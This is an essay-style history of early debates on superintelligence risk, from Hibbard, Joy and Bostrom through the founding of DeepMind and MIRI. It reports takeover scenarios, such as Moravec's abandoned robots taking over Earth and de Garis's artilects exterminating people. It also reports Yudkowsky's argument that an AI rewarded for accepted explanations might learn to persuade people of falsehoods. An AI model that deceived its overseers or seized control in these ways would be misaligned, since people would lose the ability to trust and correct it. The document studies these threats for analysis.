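Hibbard had always been more afraid of the people who would own the machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that "wealthy organizations" would run the most powerful AIs on computers costing billions of dollars. Companies would teach their AIs to value profit, and governments would teach theirs to value power. Since the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" undefined, the owners could define them to suit themselves. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules.

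Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that "the problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anyone fighting over which values to give an AI was "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because nobody yet knew how to give it any. He believed that anyone who did learn how would understand enough to choose values that represented everyone. He also challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make things safer. Hibbard drafted one, but said he supported regulation because AI would probably be dangerous without it, not because he was confident that regulation would work.

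In a message that month, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said he thought the dispute came down mainly to speed. If one program might improve itself abruptly, everything depends on whether its designers got it right, whereas slow development gives governments time to learn and intervene. But both dangers can be real. As long as nobody can control a superintelligence, the accident Yudkowsky feared is the more urgent worry, but solving that problem would give somebody the power Hibbard feared. Yudkowsky's confidence that anyone able to build a safe machine would also be fair was little more than a hope. It resembled his old belief that great intelligence brings goodness, now applied to the programmers.

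Hibbard's prediction about ownership has held up well, since a few large companies now build the most powerful AI systems in enormous data centres. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he restated his view that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn them, but said that learning them would not give it the goal of following them. He credited Omohundro and Bostrom with the argument that a machine's pursuit of resources could threaten humanity. Hibbard answered that any reasonable person gives the worst possible score to a future in which machines kill everyone for their atoms, so a machine with an accurate model of human values would do the same. His answer is true of a machine whose goals come from that model, but he and Muehlhauser were discussing the problem of how to build such a machine.

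In December 2012, the institute awarded Hibbard its prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, and he became one of the institute's research associates. But in a 2016 entry in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, he repeated that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

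## Did the early writers want to speed technology up, steer it or give parts of it up?

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up parts of technology. Kurzweil and Bostrom wanted to steer it. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built as fast as possible. Moravec was content for machines to replace humanity, as long as people had a comfortable retirement first.

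The amount of danger each writer saw does not reliably predict what he recommended. Kurzweil thought humanity's chance of surviving the new technologies was only better than even, but he still wanted research to continue. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early partly because he feared what other inventions might do without it.

### Moravec's heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec looked forward to a world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had taken its place. He argued that people pass on genes and culture. Genes need living bodies, but culture already exists partly in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could continue without human beings. Moravec counted such machines as descendants because they would inherit what people had learned. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that people should give them every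 advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Moravec also had a practical reason, according to Platt's 1995 *Wired* profile, *Superhumanism*. He expected that people in their present form would sooner or later face something they could not survive, such as the impact of a large comet, but minds that could live anywhere might outlast it.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described how humanity's retirement might work. Governments would tax fully automated companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Only humans would vote. Laws would be built into the companies' software so that the companies would not try to break them, and "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any rogue. People could still become superintelligences, but they would have to give up their legal standing as humans, accept a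 severance payment and leave Earth.

Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. Moravec agreed that it was. He said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did, and he also thought the arrangement would not last. If a company went bankrupt and left its research robots in space, he said, they would compete, evolve and eventually take over the Earth. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

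Some critics were horrified. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Platt quotes, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contains a more exact objection, in an appendix on how evolution might go wrong. If some machines spend part of their resources on things that people value, such as play, and grow by 9 per cent in each round, while others spend everything on growth and grow by 10 per cent, the second kind will own about 9,000 times as much after 1,000 rounds. Without nearly perfect protection for property, the playful machines could die out. The survivors might do nothing that people would think worthwhile, and might not even be conscious.

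Moravec's own story about the abandoned robots fits this objection. Children resemble their parents because they inherit their genes, but after a long competition the machines would keep only the human traits that helped them compete. Moravec told Platt that people like himself had no more influence than "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". In *Mind Children*, though, he had written that people could now see far enough ahead to guide evolution themselves.

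### Joy's case for giving things up

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls meeting Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 and hearing him say that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and one passage troubled Joy more than any other. Its writer suggested that people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss the argument.

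Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000 and attracted attention partly because he had helped create the Java programming language and an influential version of the Unix operating system. Markoff (2000) reported it as a break with an industry that was usually optimistic and pleased with itself.

Three fields worried Joy most: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He gave four main reasons why they differed from nuclear weapons:

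1. All three can produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
2. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information. The newer technologies will need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group, or even one person, could cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone.
3. Governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. Companies are developing the newer technologies for profit, and nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.
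4. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests and measure radioactivity, but dangerous research in the newer fields is hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial work.

Joy then considered other ways to avoid the danger. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the problem with them. Drexler's active shields might malfunction like an overactive immune system and attack the living things they were supposed to protect. Joy also believed that nobody could build them in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

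His argument is stronger for germs than for robots. A virus's genetic instructions are short enough to send by email, while the data centres behind the strongest AI systems are hard to hide. The danger from superintelligence also doesn't depend on copying, because the machine that Yudkowsky came to fear, with great intelligence and the wrong goal, could be the only one of its kind.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that invented them might end up arming terrorists and hostile states. This gives a country a reason to stop even if its rivals cheat, as the Soviet Union did. The argument is weaker for a cancer drug or a computer chip, because a company that gives these up loses money and its competitors gain.

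Joy accepted that enforcement would be hard. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strict code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report colleagues who broke it even at great personal cost. He expected people to resist the loss of privacy and companies to defend their trade secrets. But he did not specify which experiments or products people should give up.

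### Ban narrowly, defend broadly

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and said he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. He often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos shortsighted for doubting that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. Joy quotes Kurzweil, a famous optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and the philosopher John Leslie as putting the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more. Kurzweil's estimate therefore allows for a higher risk than Leslie's minimum.

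The two men disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil thought nobody could ban nanotechnology as a whole, because miniaturisation in every industry was leading to it through countless separate projects. He also argued that a broad ban would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people as the only experts.

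This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a secret group would have to work without the suppliers, conferences and published results that make ordinary research quick. A ban might therefore slow the work greatly even if it could not end it.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. Unlike a bacterium, which carries its own DNA and can multiply wherever it finds food, Merkle's machines would have to receive their instructions from a secure central computer. If the machines escaped, their owners could stop the copying by ending the broadcast.

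Merkle's design would help prevent accidents, but someone who wanted a weapon could build a replicator that carried its own instructions. Kurzweil therefore also called for regulators, computer-assisted surveillance and defences designed for each technology. He was reassured by the example of computer viruses, which copy themselves and had once seemed likely to destroy the networks they infected. He estimated that the damage they did was worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He argued that people would respond far more intensely to replicators that could kill.

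But programmers improved their defences against computer viruses by studying earlier attacks, and they could usually repair the damage. People might not get a second chance to stop a lethal replicator.

None of these safeguards would reliably contain a machine cleverer than its guards. Kurzweil asked in the same essay who could say that such robots would remain friendly, but he proposed no specific defence against them. This may be because he expected people to merge with machines, and people who were part of the superintelligence would have less reason to fear it. Joy thought a mind moved into a machine was far more likely to lose its humanity than to keep it. People would also have to merge before separate machines had pulled far ahead of them.

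### Society pushes back

The other well-known reply came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision because he looked at technology and left out people. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither happened. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours of the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl plants slowed the spread of nuclear power to a crawl.

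They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable barely a year earlier. By the time Joy's essay appeared, protesters were challenging the food company Cargill over its patents, consumers were boycotting modified foods, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that after one step towards a technology, they treat the remaining steps as trivial. Joy's essay, for example, discussed a short chain of amino acids that could copy itself in a laboratory, and elsewhere a whole species of robots. Brown and Duguid thought the gap between the two was enormous, and that regulation and public resistance would affect every stage of development.

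Brown and Duguid's best idea was the "self-unfulfilling prophecy", a warning that helps to prevent what it predicts because people act on it. Their examples were Thomas Malthus, who warned that population would outgrow the food supply, and H. G. Wells, who warned that technology would crush society. They put Joy in the same tradition and thought society should be grateful to him.

This supports Joy more than Brown and Duguid seem to have intended. Protests, regulations and treaties are ways of giving up a technology, or at least limiting it, and they depend on enough people believing the warning. A public that relaxed because it believed society always adapts would be less likely to adapt. In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version of their reply, they agreed that self-copying technologies posed a profound challenge, but complained that tunnel vision made the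 threats look too large and the possible solutions too small.

Nuclear history is also less comforting than they suggested. Public opposition held back power stations far more than weapons, which governments built by the tens of thousands because they thought their security depended on them. Chernobyl changed people's minds, but only once the disaster had happened. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* lists as a distinguishing feature of such risks that trial and error doesn't work, because no one can learn from an accident that kills everybody.

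Brown and Duguid were also wrong about how quickly machines would improve. Their claim that robots were a long way from making good dance partners has held up better than their claims about learning and speech. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and were far from being able to chatter like C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. Machines now learn and talk fluently.

### The cost of saying no

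Max More answered Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He accused Joy of ignoring what others had already written about these technologies and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. In 2004, after an Extropy Institute summit, More turned his view into a general rule.

More was arguing against the precautionary principle, which appears in several environmental treaties. A 1999 version holds that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before scientists have established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity must bear the burden of proof. In a 2004 draft, *The Proactionary Principle*, he moved that burden to the people who want restrictions and required them to count what everyone would lose without the technology.

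Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 50,000 people. Two years of extra tests would find the defect. On average the tests would prevent 2,500 deaths, but 20,000 people would die because of the delay, so by More's reasoning the regulator should approve the drug now. A regulator who counts only the harm the drug might do will make the wrong choice. More also argued that because people in richer countries tend to be healthier, rules that slow economic growth can cause deaths even when they are meant to protect health.

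The same arithmetic gives a very different result when a technology could kill everyone. About 6.4 billion people were alive in 2004, so a 1 per cent risk of human extinction amounted to 64 million deaths on average, not counting people who might have been born later. Under More's principle, people should prefer the measure with the best expected outcome, which would make this risk an urgent priority. But they should also put proven threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones. The principle allows restrictions only when harm is both serious and significantly probable, and a 1 per cent risk might fail that test.

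More did give priority to irreversible harm over temporary harm, so a follower of his principle could still argue for strict limits on superintelligence. But he also wanted people to learn by acting, which is sensible for pesticides or X-rays because people can withdraw a harmful product and compensate the victims. For a danger that allows no second attempt, people would need good evidence beforehand, and there was very little in 2004. Without that evidence, More's principle would have let the builders continue, while the precautionary principle would have stopped them.

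The 2004 version of *The Proactionary Principle* mainly addressed people who proposed restrictions. In 2005, More revised it to also give responsibilities to those deciding whether and how to develop a technology. On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly took up More's point about the harms of inaction and added that in a fast-changing world, leaving things as they are has penalties that may become visible only over time.

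### The order of inventions

Bostrom agreed with Vinge that competition makes bans unreliable. In *Existential Risks*, he wrote that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needs no rare materials or big factories. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer may work well enough even if a few people break it, but a single breach of a ban on replicators that can destroy all life could be fatal.

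He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He called his policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would involve promoting vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying work that helps people make weapons. The order matters even if the world ends up with both a germ and its vaccine, because an attack may do little harm if the vaccine is ready first, whereas a vaccine that arrives five years after the germ leaves everyone in danger for those five years.

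Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence and nanotechnology, and wanted superintelligence to come first. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whatever they did. He also thought a superintelligence could quickly design defences against nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive could matter. Suppose superintelligence brings a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology brings a 1 per cent risk each year until somebody builds good defences. Suppose also that those defences take a year to build with a superintelligence's help and are never built without it.

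- **Nanotechnology first, by 20 years.** The chance of surviving those years is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. The chance of then surviving superintelligence is 90 per cent. The total risk is about 26 per cent.
- **Superintelligence first.** The chance of surviving it is 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving the one dangerous year of nanotechnology is 99 per cent. The total risk is about 11 per cent.

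The result depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If builders have to rush to finish first, they may make more mistakes. In this example, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk from superintelligence above about 26 per cent. Bostrom saw one important exception to his preferred order. If superintelligence would be safer as uploaded human minds than as artificial intelligence, nanotechnology might be worth having first, because it would make uploading much easier.

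The policy also depends on knowing which technologies protect people, which is often unclear. A laboratory that develops a vaccine against a dangerous virus also learns a lot about the virus. Bostrom called advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral", unless responsible countries make them and gain a lead over their enemies. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so several could use this exception to justify the same race.

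He supported enforcement as well as persuasion. If dangerous replicators became easy to build before anyone had defences, he wanted countries to restrict the technology together and monitor one another. They would put pressure on any country that refused and, as a last resort, use force against it, even if it had attacked nobody.

### A war over the machines

Hugo de Garis, a researcher trying to build artificial brains, expected a much larger war. He had been writing about the politics of superhuman machines since 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) called such a machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", and thought computer technology could produce brain-like machines within one or two generations.

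De Garis published his book *The Artilect War* in 2005 and later summarised it in a conference paper of the same name. In the paper, he predicts that the dominant political question later this century will be whether humanity should remain the dominant species. "Cosmists" will want to build artilects, which he thinks could be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. "Terrans" will oppose them, and "Cyborgs" will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. He expects a war between Cosmists and Terrans to kill billions of people.

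In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis explains how the war might start. Nobody could guarantee that artilects would not treat people as pests and exterminate them. If the Cosmists insisted on building them anyway, some Terrans would decide that killing the Cosmists was justified to save the species. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis based his estimate of the death toll on the 20th century, when about 200 million people died for political reasons, and assumed that later weapons would be much more destructive.

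The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco thought de Garis's forecast was too gloomy. In *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, Abbott (2012) quotes Prisco's view that humanity is gradually becoming gentler, and reports that he was confident the Cosmists would not start a war. This is only a partial reply, because de Garis expected the Terrans to strike first.

There are better reasons to doubt the forecast. It requires people to divide into hostile camps, but Moravec's account of how robots would spread suggests that many might never choose a side. People would buy a cleaning robot, then one that could learn, then one that seemed to understand them. Terrans could also try elections, laws and inspections long before they considered killing anyone. Billions of deaths would require major powers to take opposite sides, since a few angry groups could not fight on that scale.

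Still, de Garis's idea is less strange next to Bostrom's plan to use force against a country that refused to control nanotechnology. If one powerful state believed that a rival's machine would kill everyone, it might think an attack was justified. On the Extropians list, Finney (1997) suggested another possible outcome. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* compared de Garis's future with Moravec's, in which the builders leave and their machines do not disturb the Earth for some time. That might postpone the war, but Moravec expected the machines to return.

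De Garis did not stop building. When he wrote his summary, he was directing the "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University.

### Danger, control and speed

The table lists each writer's answers to three questions separately, because people often treat the answers as a single optimistic or pessimistic attitude. It includes Vinge and Yudkowsky for comparison.

| Writer | Is it dangerous? | Can people stop it? | Should they hurry? |
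|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes, it will probably replace humanity, which he accepted | No | Yes, help the machines to develop |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes, possibly fatal | No | He preferred to amplify human intelligence |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Nanotechnology is; a superintelligence would probably do what was right | No, people can choose only what comes first | Yes, as fast as possible |
| Joy | Yes | Yes, with inspections and a code of conduct | No, give up the most dangerous research |
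| Kurzweil | Yes, but the chance of survival is better than even | Only in narrow areas | Continue, and build defences |
| Brown and Duguid | Perhaps, but not soon | Society can slow and redirect it | No general answer |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, at least a 25 per cent chance of existential disaster | Not reliably, though people can change the order | Yes for superintelligence and defences, no for weapons |
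| More, 2004 | Sometimes, but so is stagnation | Broad bans are unrealistic and harmful | Leave people free to innovate |
| De Garis, 2005 | Yes, both the machines and the war over them | Opponents may try by force | He kept building |

Vinge argued that competition will lead somebody to build the machines even if the law forbids it. That is a reason to hurry only if waiting would make things worse. A person who is certain to face a dangerous operation may still prefer to have it next year, when the surgeon has had more practice.

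Yudkowsky and Bostrom both saw nanotechnology as a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a war that only a superintelligence could prevent, and Bostrom expected a long period without adequate defences against it. They also took into account the people who would die before superintelligence arrived. *Existential Risks* points out that if the aim is to let people now alive share in a much better future, an eighty-year delay would be a disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. Bostrom left open whether to define the aim that way.

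The argument from nanotechnology is weaker now because no one has built assemblers, so the dangerous years that superintelligence was supposed to shorten have not begun. In the example above, if nanotechnology is still decades away, waiting ten years for a safer superintelligence adds no risk from replicators. A superintelligence might also help prevent pandemics and nuclear war, but those dangers would have to be large enough on their own to justify the hurry.

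## How did these ideas reach universities, donors and AI laboratories?

The ideas spread mainly through a small group of people who attended the same conferences, read the same blogs and sometimes funded one another's work. In 2005 superintelligence was still a subject for mailing lists and futurist societies. By the end of 2015 Oxford had an institute that studied it, Nick Bostrom had written a bestseller about it, and two organisations, DeepMind and OpenAI, were trying to build human-level machines while saying they took the dangers seriously.

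Records often show who met, who paid and who wrote what, but rarely what changed anyone's mind. Many claims about influence are therefore inferences, even when a meeting is well documented.

### Oxford and Silicon Valley

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers. Anders Sandberg, from the Extropians' mailing list, joined the staff, and Robin Hanson became a research associate. Bostrom also co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008 with two chapters by Yudkowsky, who had no degree. The institute and the book put arguments from the mailing lists into a form that other academics could cite.

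In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first Singularity Summit was held at Stanford in May 2006. Kurzweil, Drexler, Max More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, as did critics of their ideas.

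The Summits continued every year until 2012. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at about 1,000 and reported that the event was beginning to make a profit.

Thiel's documented support for the institute does not show that he shared its fears. The magazine article *DeepMind and Google* reports that he said at the 2009 Summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest worry. He was more afraid that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because he thought the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

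The blogs brought these ideas to people who did not attend conferences. Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, with sponsorship from the Oxford institute. Yudkowsky's essays there, mostly about how people reason badly, became the core of a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. Two years later the Singularity Institute reported that the site had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 20 cities. It called this community "a critical source of funding and talent". Readers who came for advice on clear thinking also found the case for Friendly AI, though visitor numbers do not measure how many accepted it.

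### A sceptical panel and a philosopher's argument

Most AI researchers were unconvinced. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, their main professional association, set up a panel to study the long-term effects of AI. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

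Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, but it also wanted more research into understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems.

The panel had far more experience of building AI than the Singularity Institute did, so its opinion carried some weight. But the interim report included little of the reasoning behind the panel's conclusion, which left critics little to examine. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He wrote that five years later many AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception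 was finally starting to work.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied an argument that other academics could take apart. He had known the idea since his student days, but wrote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit had spurred him to think about it further. This is one of the few cases where the person influenced has said so. In May 2010 Chalmers gave the argument as a lecture at Oxford, and he published it that year. Its main steps are these:

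1. People will build human-level AI, probably within centuries.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow within decades of it.
4. So there will be superintelligence within centuries.

Each step holds only if nothing such as a war, a ban or a general loss of interest prevents it. Chalmers called such obstacles "defeaters".

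For the second step, he argued that people would probably create human-level AI by a method they could improve. Engineers who had written a program could give it more memory or correct its faults, whereas parents can produce a human-level mind without knowing how to produce a better one. The argument would not apply if the first AI were a copy of a brain that nobody understood, although even that copy could run on a faster computer.

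Good had stated most of this argument in a few lines. Chalmers separated the premises, so a critic had to say which one was false. He also made a much weaker claim about timing. A person could accept "within centuries" and still agree with the AAAI panel that there was no hurry. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 contributions on the paper, so the argument had reached philosophers, whether or not it had persuaded them.

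### The case for being first

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, completed a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and won a prize for it from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he would no longer try to build an AI until he knew how to make it safe. Legg called this strategy risky in the comments that autumn.

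Legg thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He also expected that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful machine, so a group that waited for a solution would probably not be first, and its work would probably not affect the future. He preferred to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

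Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not add safety to a finished machine, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He thought researchers had to stop thinking about their rivals to see what the problem required. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that nobody gains by finishing sooner with a plan they have no reason to expect to work.

Invented figures can show what the dispute depends on. Suppose a careful group has a 5 per cent chance of being first, and its machine would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe. A faster group has a 40 per cent chance of being first, and its machine would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Anyone else's machine would have only a 10 per cent chance of being safe.

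- **With the careful group competing,** the chance of a safe outcome is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14 per cent.
- **With the faster group competing,** it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 per cent.

Legg's strategy is better here, but it would be worse if hurrying left the faster group's machine less than 20 per cent likely to be safe. The calculation also assumes that a new competitor does not make everyone else hurry, so Legg's argument, though reasonable for one group alone, is much weaker if several groups adopt it and speed each other up.

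### DeepMind meets Thiel

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and Mustafa Suleyman. Few investors were interested in AGI. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis also gave a talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit on using neuroscience to build AGI (DeepMind, *Demis Hassabis*).

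Hassabis had been preparing for a year when he approached Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He knew that Thiel loved chess and, according to Business Insider, talked about how the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet all three DeepMind founders the next day, and he later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million they raised.

The investment and the talk are well documented. The story of the introduction comes from journalists who interviewed participants years later, but it is plausible. The claim that Legg's 2008 argument was a reason for founding DeepMind is an inference. It fits the report by Metz and colleagues that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them the right people to protect the world. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the aim was to reduce the dangers without pausing the work.

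About two years later, Hassabis also raised the worry with Elon Musk over lunch. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not considered this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

### A charity evaluator's verdict

Donors asked GiveWell, an American organisation that assesses charities, whether they should support the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, said that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money.

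In the comments, Nick Beckstead compared a donation to a vote, which may have a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election. If a donation had the same chance of reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, about seven of the seven billion people then alive.

Karnofsky replied that he would pay for a tiny chance of preventing a huge disaster if he trusted the figures, but here he had no basis for any figure. He compared the appeal to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward that nobody can rule out. This is a good answer when a donor has only an impressive story to go on, but it does not settle how much evidence would justify funding the work.

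Karnofsky kept investigating the institute. When he asked what it was doing, the first project listed was a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the research on subjects such as diet (Karnofsky, 2011). In another interview (GiveWell, 2011), he questioned Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute. The published conversation cites a stronger endorsement from Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google and had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

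Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the fullest outside criticism of the institute up to that time. He raised three main objections to its reasoning:

- **A "Friendly" machine would still be extremely dangerous.** Even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
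- **The institute had overlooked "tool" AI.** Google Maps calculates a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An "agent" would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool would be much safer, and could help people work out how to build a safe agent.
- **The work would probably prove irrelevant.** Less general AI might change the world so much that earlier theories of Friendliness no longer applied. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

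He concluded that the institute was more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it, though most likely it would have no effect.

Yudkowsky answered the second objection by arguing that people could not check a superintelligence's claim that a certain DNA sequence would cure cancer the way they can check a route on a map. If programmers rewarded the machine for explanations that people accepted, it might learn to persuade them of falsehoods. He also pointed out that much software already acts without asking, such as programs that trade shares. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

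Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were both partly right. Companies later released chatbots that mainly answered questions, and learned a lot from watching people use them, as Karnofsky had hoped. They then gave similar models the ability to act because customers found agents more useful, as Muehlhauser's argument suggests.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was well run. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, 22 per cent of that year's budget. He saw no achievements to justify its supporters' belief that they were unusually rational. He suspected that its two most famous backers, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not agree with it, because Thiel wanted faster innovation and Kurzweil relied on strong institutions to keep AI safe.

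Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, staff explained that the board had reported the theft even though it expected to lose donors by doing so. The institute had not yet had an independent audit, but was hiring a bookkeeper so that it could have one.

### An early argument with Dario Amodei

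The discussion continued at a meeting in October 2013. The institute, under its new name, MIRI, published the main disagreements the next year (MIRI, 2014). Karnofsky brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist at Stanford who later co-founded Anthropic. Steinhardt and Amodei found Yudkowsky's old example of an AI filling the universe with smiling faces implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions.

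Amodei predicted that within 10 or 20 years somebody, probably Google, would build a system that could see about as well as the brain's visual cortex. He doubted that such a system would be dangerous just because nobody understood how it worked inside. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky replied that engineers might test a machine 10,000 times in simulation, but its first action in the real world would be a different kind of trial. He added that a superintelligence would have options that were not available in any test.

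This meeting is a well-documented link between the institute and Amodei, who later headed an AI laboratory. It shows that he knew the arguments well by 2013 and disputed several of them.

Karnofsky, the institute's most thorough critic, changed his mind about the importance of the subject. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had long thought his main disagreement with the institute's supporters was over Pascal's mugging. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that he had helped to create and that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute $500,000. It gave another $3.75 million in 2017, and became one of the institute's largest donors.

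### Why the word "singularity" disappeared

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. It had sold the Summit a month earlier to Singularity University, a business that Kurzweil had co-founded, and said it had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change to 2012 and gives a different reason, that the new name better described research on AI.

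The new name suited the institute's plans. Muehlhauser said at the October meeting that he had switched his focus to technical research at the beginning of 2013, partly because it appealed more to academics. The word "singularity" had also come to mean too many things, from the accelerating technological progress Kurzweil described to the end of the human era. The institute was probably glad to drop the word, though this is an inference.

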